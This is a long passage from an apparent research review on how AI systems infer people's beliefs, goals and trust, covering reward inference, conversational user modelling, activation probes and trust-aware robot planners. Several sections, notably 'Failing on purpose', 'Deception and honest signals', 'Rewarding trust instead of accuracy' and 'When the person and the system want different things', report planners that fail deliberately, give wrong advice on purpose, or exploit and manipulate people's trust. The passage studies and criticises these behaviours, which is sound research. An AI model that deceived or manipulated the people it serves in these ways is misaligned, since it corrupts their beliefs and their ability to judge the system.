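Other errors are more serious. Skalse and Abate measured the distance between true and inferred reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all ways of behaving in the same order. They found that even a tiny error in the assumed discount rate (how much less a person values later rewards) can lead to a distance of around 0.5, at which the two functions have almost nothing in common. A tiny error about how actions affect the world can be just as damaging. An error in β is harmless by comparison, since it stretches or shrinks the inferred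 rewards without changing their order.

The discount rate matters so much because very different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. For example, adding a large bonus for entering a situation and an equally large penalty for leaving it, adjusted for the delay between them, doesn't change what the person does, because the two cancel out. But they cancel exactly at only one discount rate. If the person's real rate is slightly different and the bonus and penalty are large enough, the remainder can outweigh everything the person actually cares about.

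Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also found that a small error in the model of choice can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, but their proof relied on distorting the model at exactly the actions the system had observed. They then proved that under certain conditions, the average error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The main condition is roughly that if an option loses appeal as the reward function shifts in one direction, it never regains that appeal as the shift continues. In one experiment, ten people played a game of landing a spacecraft and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The system's estimate of the landing pad's location improved as the researchers moved its model step by step from near-perfect play towards the way these people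 really played.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' error measure can treat two reward functions as close even when they rank every option in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best. These objections matter most when a system is trying to infer everything a person values. In the landing game, only the position of the pad was unknown, so a small error meant the inferred position was close to the real one. A system that picks from a few distinct goals also avoids the worst results, because its list leaves out the strange reward functions that cause them. But as Skalse and Abate point out, this works only if the true goal is on the list.

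A person's attitude to risk can distort a system's estimate of their trust. Suppose the robot arm drops one glass in 20, and the person counts a broken glass as a loss of 10 units and carrying a glass themselves as 1 unit of effort. Leaving the glass to the arm has an expected loss of 0.5 units, so a system that assumes people are neutral about risk will conclude that anyone who stops the arm must overestimate how often it fails. But someone who knows the true rate and feels the loss of a glass three times as strongly faces an expected loss of 1.5 units. It makes sense for them to step in, and showing them the arm's record would not change their mind.

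In a study published in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Mason Smith and Wenlong Zhang tested what happens when a robot gets its partner's attitude to risk wrong. They trained robot policies for risk-averse and risk-seeking partners using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people depart from weighing outcomes strictly by their probability. They then paired 38 people with the right or the wrong policy for a series of seven risky pursuit games. Teams with the wrong policy completed fewer tasks and took longer, and people rated the robot as less trustworthy. These teams also took more risks when the person was risk-averse and fewer when the person was risk-seeking, so the robot worked against its partner's preferences. Smith and Zhang created these attitudes by telling participants different things about the penalties, and they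 excluded eight people who didn't respond as intended. People's own long-standing attitudes could have a different effect.

A system can also go wrong when people don't behave like the partner it trained with. Mangalindan and colleagues tested a robot policy that had learned the building task by practising with another artificial player. Two such policies completed every simulated task, in five steps on average, but when people worked with the robot, four out of five participants gave up in frustration.

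### Asking, watching longer and staying uncertain

Asking is often the quickest way to learn what a person wants, but every question interrupts them. BALI asks a question when its uncertainty about the dish, measured by entropy, exceeds a penalty for interrupting. This penalty is highest just after a question and then falls. The system chooses the question expected to reduce its uncertainty the most. For instance, asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled distinguishes oatmeal from a parfait. In Ghose and colleagues' simulations, about two questions per session raised the share of correct top guesses from 57.5% to between 75% and 79%, depending on the language model. However, the simulated cooks never made mistakes, and the researchers tried the system with only three real people. The system took 12 to 14 seconds to respond at each step.

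To interpret an answer, the system must also assume something: that people know what they want and say so truthfully. The softmax rule rests on a different assumption, so the system can check answers and actions against each other. If someone says they want the ball but keeps walking past it, the system can tell that something in its model is wrong.

Watching longer helps if the person learns something new. When the person in the toy example reaches the left side of the room, they see the doll and find out about the swap. If they then turn round and head for the other side, the probability that they want the ball rises from 74% to 96%. By then, however, it is too late for the system to save them the trip to the wrong side.

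A system can also act while it is still unsure of the person's goal. CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals it still considers possible. In one problem, the person asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two. It opens the one that leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, which helps whichever of these the person wants. But its planning method ignores what it might learn later, so it gives no value to asking a question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list this as something to improve. Smith and Zhang likewise recommend that robots plan for the possibility that their model of a person's attitude to risk is wrong.

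If there is a 74% chance that the person wants the ball, a robot that fetched it would bring the wrong toy about one time in four. If the robot instead mentioned that someone had swapped the toys, it would help in the 80% of cases where the person doesn't know about the swap, whichever toy they want. In the other 20%, it would take a moment of their attention.

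## Inferring beliefs and goals from conversation with a language model

People reveal things in conversation that their movements do not, such as their goals, what they have seen and sometimes, unintentionally, a mistaken belief. A language model can use these remarks to reconstruct what the person has seen, assign explicit probabilities to their possible beliefs and goals, or save a written profile of them. It also forms estimates of the person in its internal activations, which researchers can read.

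Suppose Maya asks an assistant to book her on the 9:00 train. The railway cancels that train, so the assistant moves her to the 9:40 and emails her about it. Later she writes, "Remind me to leave at 8:30." The station is 20 minutes away. Maya may not have read the email, or she may just like to be early.

### Reconstructing what the person saw

The assistant's language model works from the full record, which includes an email that Maya may not have opened. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, use the term "perspective leakage" for the error that can follow, in which a model answers from the true state of the world instead of from what the person believes. Their method, also called UserHarness, has the model build a separate record of each person's view. It goes through a story one event at a time:

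1. It picks out what each person could observe, such as events in the same room or messages addressed to them.
2. It updates each person's beliefs from those observations alone. Someone who missed a change keeps their old belief.
3. It works out what each person would do, given their goal and their beliefs.
4. It updates the state of the world and moves on to the next event.

If Maya hasn't opened the email, the assistant's record of her beliefs still has the train leaving at 9:00, so leaving home at 8:30 is a sensible plan. The assistant can detect that her belief differs from the booking and tell her about the change. A model that used only the booking might set the reminder without telling her about the change.

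The record can also include what a person believes about other people's beliefs. If two people watch an object move, each can believe that the other saw it, but this doesn't apply to moves made after one of them leaves the room. To answer a multiple-choice question, UserHarness rejects any option that would require a person to know something they never observed or to act against their beliefs and goals.

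A model given rules for tracking beliefs and goals still makes many mistakes if it has to apply them in its own written reasoning. Qian and colleagues tested this on five sets of theory-of-mind questions. GPT-5.4 averaged 72.6% when it answered directly and 77.7% when the prompt also told it to track observations, beliefs and goals. It averaged 95.6% with UserHarness, which keeps a record of these outside the model's reasoning. When the researchers let models overrule the record whenever they judged it wrong, accuracy fell for every model tested because the models rejected many correct conclusions.

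UserHarness scored highest with Claude Opus, averaging 95.9%, compared with 82.4% for AutoToM, the system that Zhang and colleagues built. AutoToM ran on the older GPT-4o, but the choice of model probably doesn't explain the gap, since UserHarness reached 93.9% even with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Most of the remaining errors involved long chains of beliefs about beliefs, future actions and social intentions.

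These gains may not carry over fully to conversation. Some of the test stories are evidently regular enough to solve by formula. A version of UserHarness with hand-written rules and no language model averaged 75.6% and answered every question in one set correctly, though the researchers had refined its rules on the test questions (without seeing the answers). In another set, the rules alone got 6.8% right, compared with 95.4% when a language model helped to interpret the stories. The stories also include who was in the room when something happened, whereas an assistant often can't tell whether someone has read an email.

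### Keeping probabilities during a conversation

When the assistant doesn't know what Maya has seen, it can track several hypotheses. *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) describes a system that lists things a user might need and rescores them after every reply. For each hypothesis, it tells a language model to act as a user with that need and computes how likely the model is to write what the user actually wrote. It then converts these scores into a probability for each hypothesis. The system adds a hypothesis if the list seems to be missing an interpretation or the probabilities stay too even, and drops the least likely one when the list gets too long.

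This is close to inverse planning, with the language model supplying the assumption about how people turn needs into words. But the system averages its scores over the tokens (words or parts of words) in a message, while Bayes' rule would multiply their probabilities. Suppose Maya's message has ten tokens, each typically 1.65 times as likely if she hasn't seen the email as if she has. Multiplying gives a ratio of about 150 for the whole message, while averaging keeps it at 1.65. Averaging stops small errors from building up over a long message, but it makes the system slow to respond to strong evidence.

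*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) uses a language model to compare candidate goals in pairs and judge which fits the conversation better. The system estimates how consistently the model prefers a goal as (*w* + 1) / (*w* + *l* + 2), where *w* is the goal's number of wins and *l* its number of losses. A goal that won its only comparison gets 0.67, and one that won eight out of nine gets 0.82 with much less uncertainty. The system treats a goal as settled only when the estimate is high and the uncertainty is low. However, a wrong goal can meet both conditions if the model consistently prefers it.

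*MindZero* (2026) trains a model to output the hypotheses and their probabilities directly. This saves the computation needed to work out what the person would do under each hypothesis, but it leaves designers no intermediate calculation to check.

In the building experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, the five students and the robot could also talk to each other. Two versions of the robot used the same language model to plan, hold spoken conversations and revise rejected moves, but only one of them estimated the student's hidden goal. A third version followed the reinforcement-learning policy. Mean trust beforehand was 68.6.

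| Version of the robot | Mean steps | Mean trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement-learning policy | 10.2 | 57.1 |

The figure of 10.2 steps combines one student who finished in nine steps with four who gave up after eight to fourteen, so it is not a completion time.

The two language-model versions differed by only 1.2 steps and 3.8 points of trust. Even if all five students had needed fewer steps with goal inference, five results would all point the same way by chance one time in 16. The robot also updated its estimate only about twice per task, so the inference had few opportunities to help. The pilot shows that the method can run with real people and justifies a larger test, but it doesn't show that goal inference increases trust. Trust rose by 12.5 points without goal inference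 and 16.3 with it, so most of the rise probably came from something the two versions shared. The study also didn't check whether the students' trust matched what the robot could do.

### Saving a profile between conversations

If an assistant saves a wrong guess to a user's profile, the error can affect later conversations. If the assistant infers from Maya's message that she likes to reach the station early, and saves this, it may plan long waits for her on every later trip, and she would not know that an unread email was the cause.

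*PreCoMem* (2026) tries to prevent this by separating what the user said from what the system inferred. It prompts a language model to check whether the user stated an entry in words, whether the entry describes a concrete event or feeling rather than a personality trait, and whether ten people reading the message would agree on it. Maya's request to leave at 8:30 counts as an explicit event, which the system protects and scores between 0.60 and 0.70 depending on how specific it is. "Likes to be early" counts as a tentative guess. The system sorts entries by how directly the user expressed them, but even a direct statement can go out of date.

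Commercial profiles already contain psychological details. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* gives the example of a ChatGPT memory that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". Someone might say this during a bad week and no longer feel that way when the assistant next uses the memory. Such a profile also gives a model more material for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of accuracy).

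### Reading estimates from activations

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to read a chatbot's estimates of its users. They had language models write 13,900 conversations involving users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added a phrase such as "I think the age of this user is" to each conversation and trained the probes on the activations at that point. On similar conversations not used in training, the probes identified the user's attributes correctly 94% to 98% of the time.

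With real people, accuracy averaged 78% after six turns for age, gender and education. Errors may occur because the probe misreads the chatbot's estimate or because the estimate itself is wrong. The dashboard showed one man as a woman while the chatbot was suggesting dresses, so the probe had apparently read the chatbot's mistaken estimate correctly.

Averaged over all turns, the estimates were 70% accurate for men and 59% for women. Holmov and colleagues later found that three other models tend to assume a male, European, middle-income user unless the conversation suggests otherwise. If Chen and colleagues' chatbot had a similar default, this might explain part of the gap.

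Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on artificial conversations, in which users announced their attributes, scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar conversations but only about 0.4 on natural ones. Probes trained on natural conversations scored around 0.7 on the natural ones. In both cases, the score measures agreement with the model's own answers about the user, which may be wrong.

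In all three models, the change in activations from a sceptical user to a trusting one pointed in almost the same direction as the change from a hostile user to a friendly one, or from a user with bad intentions to one with good intentions. A system that used these activations to measure trust could therefore mistake a polite person for a trusting one, or treat someone with good reasons to doubt it as an adversary. The model's estimate of a user's intentions also affects how often it refuses a request.

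Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested how such estimates relate to a model's recommendations. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in small cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and ended each with a request for five film recommendations. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models tested. Where recommendations shifted clearly, larger differences in activations usually accompanied larger changes in the recommended films. Removing the internal signal for a cue often reduced the cue's effect more than telling the model to ignore demographics did, and that instruction sometimes increased stereotyping.

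A model's written reasoning often doesn't show these effects. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities through details such as names, email addresses and jobs. When the user appeared to be a well-known figure in AI, the model became slightly less confident in predictions of its own behaviour and marked answers a little more harshly. But it mentioned recognising the user in its reasoning in fewer than 1% of the trials they checked.

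Ordinary-language descriptions of a model's activations can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was representing the user as a native speaker of that language well before it replied, often before any plausible clue had appeared. The researchers traced this to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. The descriptions also contain false details, so the researchers rely more on broad themes and on claims that recur across nearby words.

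### Showing people the estimates

Chen and colleagues used their probes in TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard beside the conversation. The dashboard shows the chatbot's estimate of each attribute with a confidence percentage. The user can set an estimate to 0% or 100%, which alters the chatbot's activations and produces a new answer. Others had proposed such a display but had not tested how users would react to it.

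Nineteen people used TalkTuner to plan a party outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. Many experimented with the controls, and nearly half found biased answers. When one man set his socioeconomic status lower, the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. In a separate test by the researchers, the chatbot said after the same change that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

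Participants wanted to see the estimates (6.1 out of 7 on average), but some found it uncomfortable and seven raised privacy concerns. One said of the chatbot's model of its user, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". Most participants were students or researchers, so other people might react differently.

Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its estimates about them. This is a weak basis for trust, since a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still give them bad travel advice. Some participants lost trust for a sounder reason. One woman found that the chatbot had been giving her worse answers when she changed her gender to male on the dashboard and the answers improved. The study didn't test whether the dashboard helped people tell good advice from bad.

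The dashboard covers four demographic attributes but none of the beliefs or goals that would help Maya. Holmov and colleagues' longer list adds intentions and emotional state, but it records trust in AI only as "skeptical" or "trusting", without distinguishing between tasks. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) takes a more general approach, training an assistant to predict a model's behaviour from a compressed version of that model's activations.

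Most of this later work has improved how researchers read and change the estimates, with less attention to how people use them. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested a related display with users, but the display showed the predicted personality of a chatbot they were designing, including how sycophantic it would be. Participants had misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. The display increased their trust but did not change how they revised their designs.

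## Estimating a person's trust and planning around it

Chen and colleagues built a planner, the trust-POMDP, that uses estimated trust to choose actions for the robot arm that clears bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a way to plan when part of the situation is hidden. The arm can see which objects are left but not how much the person trusts it. It estimates trust from what the person does and picks objects in the order with the highest expected total reward.

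### How the trust-POMDP works

At each step, the arm reaches for one of the remaining objects, and the person either lets it continue or moves the object themselves. The team earns points when the arm succeeds, earns nothing when the person intervenes, and loses points when the arm drops the can or the glass. Dropping a bottle carries no penalty because the bottles are plastic and sealed.

The model represents trust as a hidden number from 1 to 7, which stands in for everything the person has seen the arm do. Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people, who watched videos of the arm online, chose whether to intervene, and rated their trust after each object. Trust changes after each step as follows:

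new trust = *m* × old trust + *c* + random variation

The values of *m* and *c* depend on the object and on whether the arm succeeded, the arm failed, or the person intervened. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, while interventions left it unchanged or slightly lower. The more someone trusted the arm, the more trust they lost when it failed.

Trust then determines *b*, the person's estimate of the chance that the arm will succeed with a particular object. The model uses *b* to predict what the person will do:

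P(stay put) = S(*b* × r_success + (1 − *b*) × r_failure)

The part in brackets is the reward the person expects if they let the arm continue. The sigmoid function, S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns this reward into the probability that they let it continue. The probability is 50% when the expected reward is 0, which is also the expected reward for intervening. This is the softmax rule for two options, with β set to 1.

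| Object | Reward if the arm succeeds | Reward if it fails | Chance of staying put if *b* = 0.6 | Chance of staying put if *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 65% | 71% |
| Can | 2 | −4 | 40% | 80% |
| Glass | 3 | −9 | 14% | 86% |

For the glass with *b* = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−9) = −1.8, and S(−1.8) is 14%. Someone who gives the arm a 60% chance of success will therefore probably let it take a bottle but stop it from taking the glass. This is why the arm starts with the bottles. Suppose watching it clear everything else raises *b* for the glass from 0.6 to 0.9. If the arm never drops anything, its expected reward from the glass rises from 0.4 points to 2.6.

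The formula is a rough approximation. Under it, even someone who is certain that the arm will succeed has only a 73% chance of letting it take a bottle, which seems low given that dropping one carries no penalty.

To estimate trust, the arm gives each of the seven levels a probability and updates these with Bayes' rule whenever the person stays put or intervenes. It learns more from the person's response when the object is risky. Suppose *b* is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9, whichever object the arm reaches for. If the person lets the arm take a bottle, the probability that *b* is 0.9 rises only to 52%, compared with 67% for the can and 86% for the glass. The planner has to weigh what the arm would learn from an action against what it could lose.

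### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues compared the trust-POMDP with a planner that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. The trust-POMDP started with the bottles and left the glass until last. In the online experiment, 201 people worked with videos of the arm. Another 20 people worked with a real arm. The arm always succeeded, so every intervention lost the team points.

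| Reduction in interventions with the trust-POMDP | Online | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Can | 54% | 100% |
| Glass | 31% | 71% |

Teams using the trust-POMDP earned significantly more in both experiments, but people's average trust over the task hardly differed between the two planners. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because early successes raise trust more than later ones, so people who let the arm take the glass at the start gained a lot of trust at once. The trust-POMDP did better mainly because it reached for the glass after trust had grown.

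The experiments didn't test a robot arm that always took the least risky objects first without estimating trust. Because the arm never failed, this fixed order would probably have worked about as well as planning with trust estimates. The results are good evidence that a robot should consider trust when it orders its actions, but weaker evidence that it needs to track each person's trust.

Including trust also improved the predictions of people's choices only slightly. The log-likelihood, which is higher when a model fits the data better, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it. But the model with trust has at least three more adjustable values. A common rule of thumb is to subtract one point for each, which would leave the two models about equal.

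### Failing on purpose

When the simulated arm drops the glass nine times in ten, staying put has an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−9) = −7.8, compared with 0 for intervening. The planner's first solution was to start with the glass, because people are most likely to intervene before they have seen the arm succeed.

The researchers then allowed the arm to fail deliberately and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3, so dropping one sacrificed little reward. The arm reached for the can first to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person intervened, it went on to the glass. If they didn't, it inferred that their trust was high and dropped the bottles on purpose, so that they would probably stop it when it reached for the glass.

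A planner that maximised trust instead of performance started with the glass. The person would probably intervene and so never see the arm drop it. If they didn't intervene, they would have less trust to lose than they would later. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this planner averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the one that maximised performance. The gap is about the value of one bottle, but it shows that a robot can lose points by maximising trust. Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failure with real people.

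### Deception and honest signals

The arm drops bottles it could have carried, to make the person think it is less capable than it is. This is deception in the ordinary sense, although Chen and colleagues describe it as modulating trust. In its defence, the arm and the person share a goal, and the person is less likely to end up with a broken glass. The person also gets a more accurate idea of how well the arm handles glasses.

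But their opinion of how well it handles bottles becomes less accurate. The trust-POMDP can't represent this loss because it has only one number for trust. Someone who trusts the arm differently with each object may also see it drop bottles and still let it take the glass. And if people find out that the arm sometimes fails on purpose, they will learn less from its failures about what it can do.

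An honest signal would show how well the arm can handle the glass itself. The arm could reach towards it, stop and draw back, or a display could show its success rate with glasses. The simulated arm had neither option. It could not speak, and it had to keep attempting objects until the table was clear, so deliberate failure was the best of the few actions available.

*Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) presents a way for robots to show through movement what they are trying to do and why they can't do it. The robot imitates the successful motion as closely as its physical limits allow. In the user study, people understood both and were more willing to work with the robot again. Such signals have to be clear. A dropped bottle is easy to understand, but people might think an arm that stops above a glass is taking careful aim.

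Failures also do harm that the points don't include. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that froze, misplaced a piece or failed to grip one. People trusted the robot more and thought it more intelligent when it acknowledged its failures, even if it said only that something might have gone wrong. If a robot drops a bottle on purpose, truthfully explaining why would undermine its reason for doing so.

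### Modelling goals and abilities as well as trust

*Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) replaced the single trust number with separate estimates for each action. Its planner, TICC-POMDP (TICC stands for trust, intent and capability calibration), tracks three hidden variables: the person's goal, what the person can do, and what the person believes the robot can do.

An AI system needs to estimate a person's goals and abilities together. If someone never picks up a bottle of cleaning fluid, they may not want it, or they may be unable to pick it up. A robot that assumed the person could do everything would conclude that they didn't want it, and wouldn't fetch it for them.

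The planner represents a person's beliefs about the robot's ability as counts of successes and failures, and assumes the person updates these counts with each outcome they see. For example, a person who starts with the equivalent of one success and one failure for picking up sweets gives the robot a 50% chance of succeeding. After they see three failures, the count is one success out of five, or 20%.

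It also gives the robot a bonus for making the person's beliefs accurate. For each action, the bonus is the overlap between the probabilities the person believes and the true ones. If the robot can never pick up the sweets, a person who gives it a 50% chance has an overlap of 0.5, and one who gives it a 20% chance has an overlap of 0.8. The robot can therefore increase its bonus by showing what it can't do. Pretending to be unable to do something would reduce the bonus, which discourages the robot from dropping bottles deliberately. The trust-POMDP has no such deterrent. Deception is still possible with the bonus, because a large enough gain on the task could outweigh it.

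Lee and colleagues tested the planner with 28 people, who each did five rounds of shopping with a real robot. Only the person knew the shopping list, and they couldn't tell the robot what was on it. The robot couldn't pick up sweets, which it showed by hovering above them. The person couldn't pick up the cleaning fluid, and could signal when they wanted an item they couldn't pick up. Half of the yellow cups were faulty, with marks visible only under ultraviolet light, so the person had a 50% chance of picking a good one, while the robot had an 80% chance.

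People's beliefs about the robot gradually became more accurate. Over the last three rounds, teams using TICC-POMDP scored significantly higher than teams whose robot inferred only the goal, and people trusted the robot more at the end. But they were not significantly more likely to say it understood their abilities or intentions. The researchers excluded four people who failed a consistency check, leaving a small sample. The simpler robot lacked both the ability estimates and the bonus, so the study doesn't show how much each one helped.

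### Rewarding trust instead of accuracy

Other planners reward the robot for being trusted. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that scouts buildings for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. They modeled trust as the share of the person's experiences with the robot that were good, counting each failure twice as heavily as a success. When trust started at 0.67, one success raised it to 0.69, while one failure lowered it to 0.59.

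The robot's behaviour depended on what it assumed people do when they distrust it. When it assumed they would ignore its advice and decide for themselves, it gave honest advice. When it assumed they would do the opposite of what it recommended, it gave people with low trust wrong advice so that they would do the right thing. It also tried to lower their trust further, because people who always do the opposite are as easy to steer as people who always obey.

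This assumption lowered scores when it was wrong. In simulations with an accurate robot and a starting trust of 0.33, people who decided for themselves scored −711 on average when the robot assumed they would, and −809 when it assumed they would do the opposite of its recommendation. Scores are negative because they count lost time and injuries. Guo and colleagues added a bonus for gaining trust, largest at the start of the mission, which improved the score under the wrong assumption to −763. But when people did do the opposite of the recommendation, the bonus lowered the score from −768 to −833.

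Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, tried a similar bonus in a simulated card game called Cheat. A robot that knows whether an opponent is cheating advises its human partner whether to challenge them. If the partner makes a challenge, the cards are turned over and everyone can see whether the robot's advice was right. The system, ToP-ToM, adds the trust bonus only when its estimate of the partner's trust is below 0.5. (The paper's formula and results imply this, although one sentence in it describes the opposite.)

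| What the robot is rewarded for | Partner's accuracy when trust is low | Successful wrong advice, opponent cheating (cards shown) | Successful wrong advice, opponent honest (cards hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning only | 73% | 3,484 | 454 |
| Winning and trust at all times | 54% | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| ToP-ToM | 42% | 192 | 1,468 |

Compared with a robot rewarded only for winning, ToP-ToM almost eliminated the deception that the partner could discover but more than tripled the deception that stayed hidden. This is a success if the aim is to preserve trust, and the paper presents it as a good balance between trust and performance. Yet when trust was low, the partner judged the opponent correctly less often with ToP-ToM than with random advice (53%). A bonus for trust does not penalise a robot for lies that nobody notices. A bonus for accurate beliefs, like the one in TICC-POMDP, would better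 suit calibrated trust.

Designers can also set trust levels as requirements. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, planned routes for a simulated self-driving car. The requirements included that the driver's trust never fall below 2 out of 7 and that it have at least a 50% probability of being 6 or more on arrival. Of the 21 people who tried two such trips, 18 had all the requirements met on one trip and 17 on the other. Average trust was 4.6, compared with 4.4 on the shortest routes.

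These requirements set the same target however well the car drives, so a car that met them could still leave people trusting it too much. In the experiment, seeing the car handle the same kind of incident several times did not always raise trust, which casts doubt on a common assumption in trust models. Some participants said they would have trusted the car more if it had braked earlier for pedestrians, even though it had handled the incidents successfully.

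### When the person and the system want different things

The arm and the person at the table share a goal. When goals differ, a system can use the same kind of planning against the person. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes a robot and a person setting a table, each of whom would rather the other carried the plates. If the person knows how little effort carrying takes the robot, the robot carries four plates and the person none. If the person doesn't know this and takes the robot's behaviour at face value, the robot carries one plate, and the person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two more. The robot's score rises from 2.4 to 2.8, the person's falls from 4 to 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four.

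In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) studied a self-driving car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. If the driver learns that the car always gives way, they stop letting it in. The BAIT planner estimates how likely the driver thinks the car is to yield, and can behave unpredictably to keep the driver unsure.

Thirty people each drove through 20 merges with three versions of the car in a simulator. The median trust rating was 5 out of 7 for the predictable version, 2 for the unpredictable one, and 3 for the one that switched between the two. People gave way to the switching version about as much as to the unpredictable one, and significantly more than to the predictable one. The car gained influence by making itself harder to understand, which is the opposite of conveying trust. BAIT rejects manoeuvres that it predicts would be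 too risky, which protects the driver's safety but not the accuracy of their beliefs.

### How beliefs carry over between tasks

Starting with the bottles works only if people's experience with them affects what they expect with the glass. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how far beliefs carry over between tasks that are much less alike. They had 240 people use a simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, in varying orders. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trip planning and 90% on the picture questions. In each of ten rounds per task, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, and then saw the correct answer.

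Experience in one task carries over only partly to the next. People who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the assistant's accuracy started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Carry-over may be stronger between picking up a bottle and picking up a glass, which the same robot arm does in much the same way. This effect also makes it riskier for the arm to fail deliberately, because someone who sees it drop bottles may start to doubt it in other tasks that it does well.

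Like the operators in Lee and See's review, people relied on the assistant less when they were confident in their own ability. The trust-POMDP's choice rule leaves out this confidence. It gives every intervention a reward of 0, as if everyone were equally sure of carrying the glass safely. A person who often breaks glasses might let the arm carry the glass even if they have little trust in the arm, and the planner would overestimate their trust.

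Trust can also depend on the pattern of failures. In Tabatabaei and colleagues' experiment, a robot that failed in several ways lost more trust than one that kept failing in the same way. A planner can't determine from a single trust number whether the next failure will be familiar to the person.

Biswas and colleagues also measured how quickly people learn. Before each task, they asked people how one right or wrong answer would change their estimate, and used the replies to calculate how much each person should update under Bayes' rule. People changed their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as they should have. TICC-POMDP assumes that people update fully. If someone gives the robot a 50% chance of picking up the sweets, based on the equivalent of one success and one failure, the planner predicts that this will fall to 33% after another failure. If the person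 updated only half as much, it would fall to about 42%, and the robot might stop demonstrating too soon.

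## Adjusting advice when trust is too high or too low

A robot arm can build trust by choosing which object to pick up first. An adviser that only recommends answers has no such choice, but it can change what it shows with each recommendation. Srinivasan and Thomason propose that it respond to the person's current trust, without planning ahead as the trust-POMDP does:

1. Before each recommendation, estimate how much the person trusts the adviser.
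2. If trust is low, add reasons why the recommendation may be right, so that the person considers it properly.
3. If trust is high, add reasons why it may be wrong, or make the person wait before deciding.
4. Otherwise, show only the recommendation and how confident the adviser is in it.

### Experiments with laypeople and doctors

Srinivasan and Thomason tested this on laypeople answering two-choice science questions and on doctors choosing among four diagnoses. Each participant worked through 30 problems. On each one, they gave an answer, saw the assistant's answer and its confidence, and then answered again. They then learned which answer was right and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

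The researchers simulated the assistant so they could control how often it was right. One version was right 71% of the time, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy. Another, which only laypeople used, was right 64% of the time and overconfident. Without help, laypeople got 67% of the questions right, and doctors got 74% of the diagnoses right.

Laypeople, like the doctors, over-relied most when their trust was high and under-relied most when it was low. The researchers therefore treated ratings below 5 as low trust and ratings above 8 as high trust. GPT-4o wrote the reasons, which were three or four sentences long.

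| What the assistant added | Error it was meant to reduce | Total inappropriate reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting reasons at low trust | Under-reliance fell 13–31% | Fell 9–38% | Rose 10–19% |
| Counter-reasons at high trust | Over-reliance fell 10–23% | Fell 19–36% | Rose 8–20% |

Total inappropriate reliance is the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate, so it weights the two errors equally, though one may be worse than the other for a doctor.

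These gains apply only to moments when trust was low or high and the person had at first disagreed with the assistant. Such moments were unevenly spread, and in most conditions fewer than ten people had enough of them for a per-person average of over- or under-reliance. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent across the two tasks, but its size is uncertain.

The timing of the reasons mattered as well as their content. Doctors who saw supporting reasons on every case made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. Laypeople who always saw counter-reasons from the overconfident assistant did worse when their trust was high than those who never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw supporting reasons saw too many misleading ones. This is plausible, because they had told GPT-4o to argue convincingly for each option, correct or not, so when the assistant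 was wrong, its supporting reasons defended the wrong answer.

Using supporting reasons at low trust and counter-reasons at high trust in the same session gave the best overall accuracy on both tasks.

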